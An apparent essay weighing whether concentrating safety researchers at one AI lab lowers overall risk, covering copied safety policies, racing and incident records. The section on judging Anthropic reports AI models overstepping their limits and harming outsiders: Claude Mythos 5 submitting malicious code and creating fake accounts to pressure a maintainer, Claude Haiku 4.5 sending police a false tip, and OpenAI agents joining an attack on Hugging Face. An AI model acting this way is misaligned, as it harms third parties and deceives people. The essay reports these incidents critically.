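Whether these staff moves make the world safer depends on where the danger comes from. In a hypothetical case, two equally advanced labs have 200 safety researchers between them. A lab with no safety researchers would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and every 50 a lab employs would halve its chance.

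| Safety researchers at A and B | Risk from A | Risk from B | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 175 and 25 | 0.9% | 7.1% | 7.9% |

Moving 75 people from B to A makes A safer but raises the total risk, because they reduced risk more at B than they do at A. If A is well ahead and only the most advanced models are dangerous, only A's risk matters, and the move cuts it from 2.5% to 0.9%. Anthropic and OpenAI are close competitors, so the table probably fits their situation better.

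The example leaves out research that labs share. If lab A publishes a good way to detect deception in models, lab B can use it without hiring anyone from A, though B still needs staff who want to use it and managers who will accept a delay. A large group at one lab may also manage projects that several small groups couldn't.

A careful lab might also set a standard that others copy. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy requiring stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one the following May. This fits Amodei's claim that rivals copy Anthropic's practices to compete for staff. But governments were also asking for such policies, and METR had helped develop the idea, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit. A lab that copies the policy may also be less willing to follow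 it.

The effect on the race between labs is harder to judge. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race started anyway. Since then, Anthropic has had some of the field's most cautious people working on some of the most capable models, which gives OpenAI and Google a strong competitor to keep up with. Those two would surely have raced each other without Anthropic, though perhaps a little more slowly.

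### Judging Anthropic by the same tests

Anthropic's models have also misbehaved outside their tests. In July 2026, during a test by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had switched on internet access, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. That month, Claude Haiku 4.5 also sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website.

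| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What did the models do? | About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face | One model attacked a software project, another sent police a false tip |
| How much harm followed? | Agents broke into another company's systems | No harm from the attack, according to the institute; police marked the tip as spam |
| What did the company change? | Ended live internet access in frontier training | Suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations |

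OpenAI's accident was clearly worse. But Anthropic took two months to find and report the false tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Benton, who had just left the company's safety team, thought it was partly luck that Anthropic hadn't had an accident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. One year is too short to tell which lab is more careful. If two equally careful labs each had a 20% chance of a serious accident every year, there would be a 32% chance that exactly one of them had one in any given year.

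Anthropic's openness also affects its reputation, which makes it harder to compare with other labs. A lab that looks carefully for incidents and publishes them will seem less safe than one that doesn't look. Hubinger has publicly admitted that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence, which is alarming, but it would be more alarming if he felt unable to say so.

A large safety team may have little power, so counting safety researchers doesn't solve this problem. It would be more useful to know how often safety staff have delayed a launch and how much computing power they actually get. OpenAI's superalignment team looked impressive in 2023 by headcount and public promises, but the company dissolved it less than a year later.
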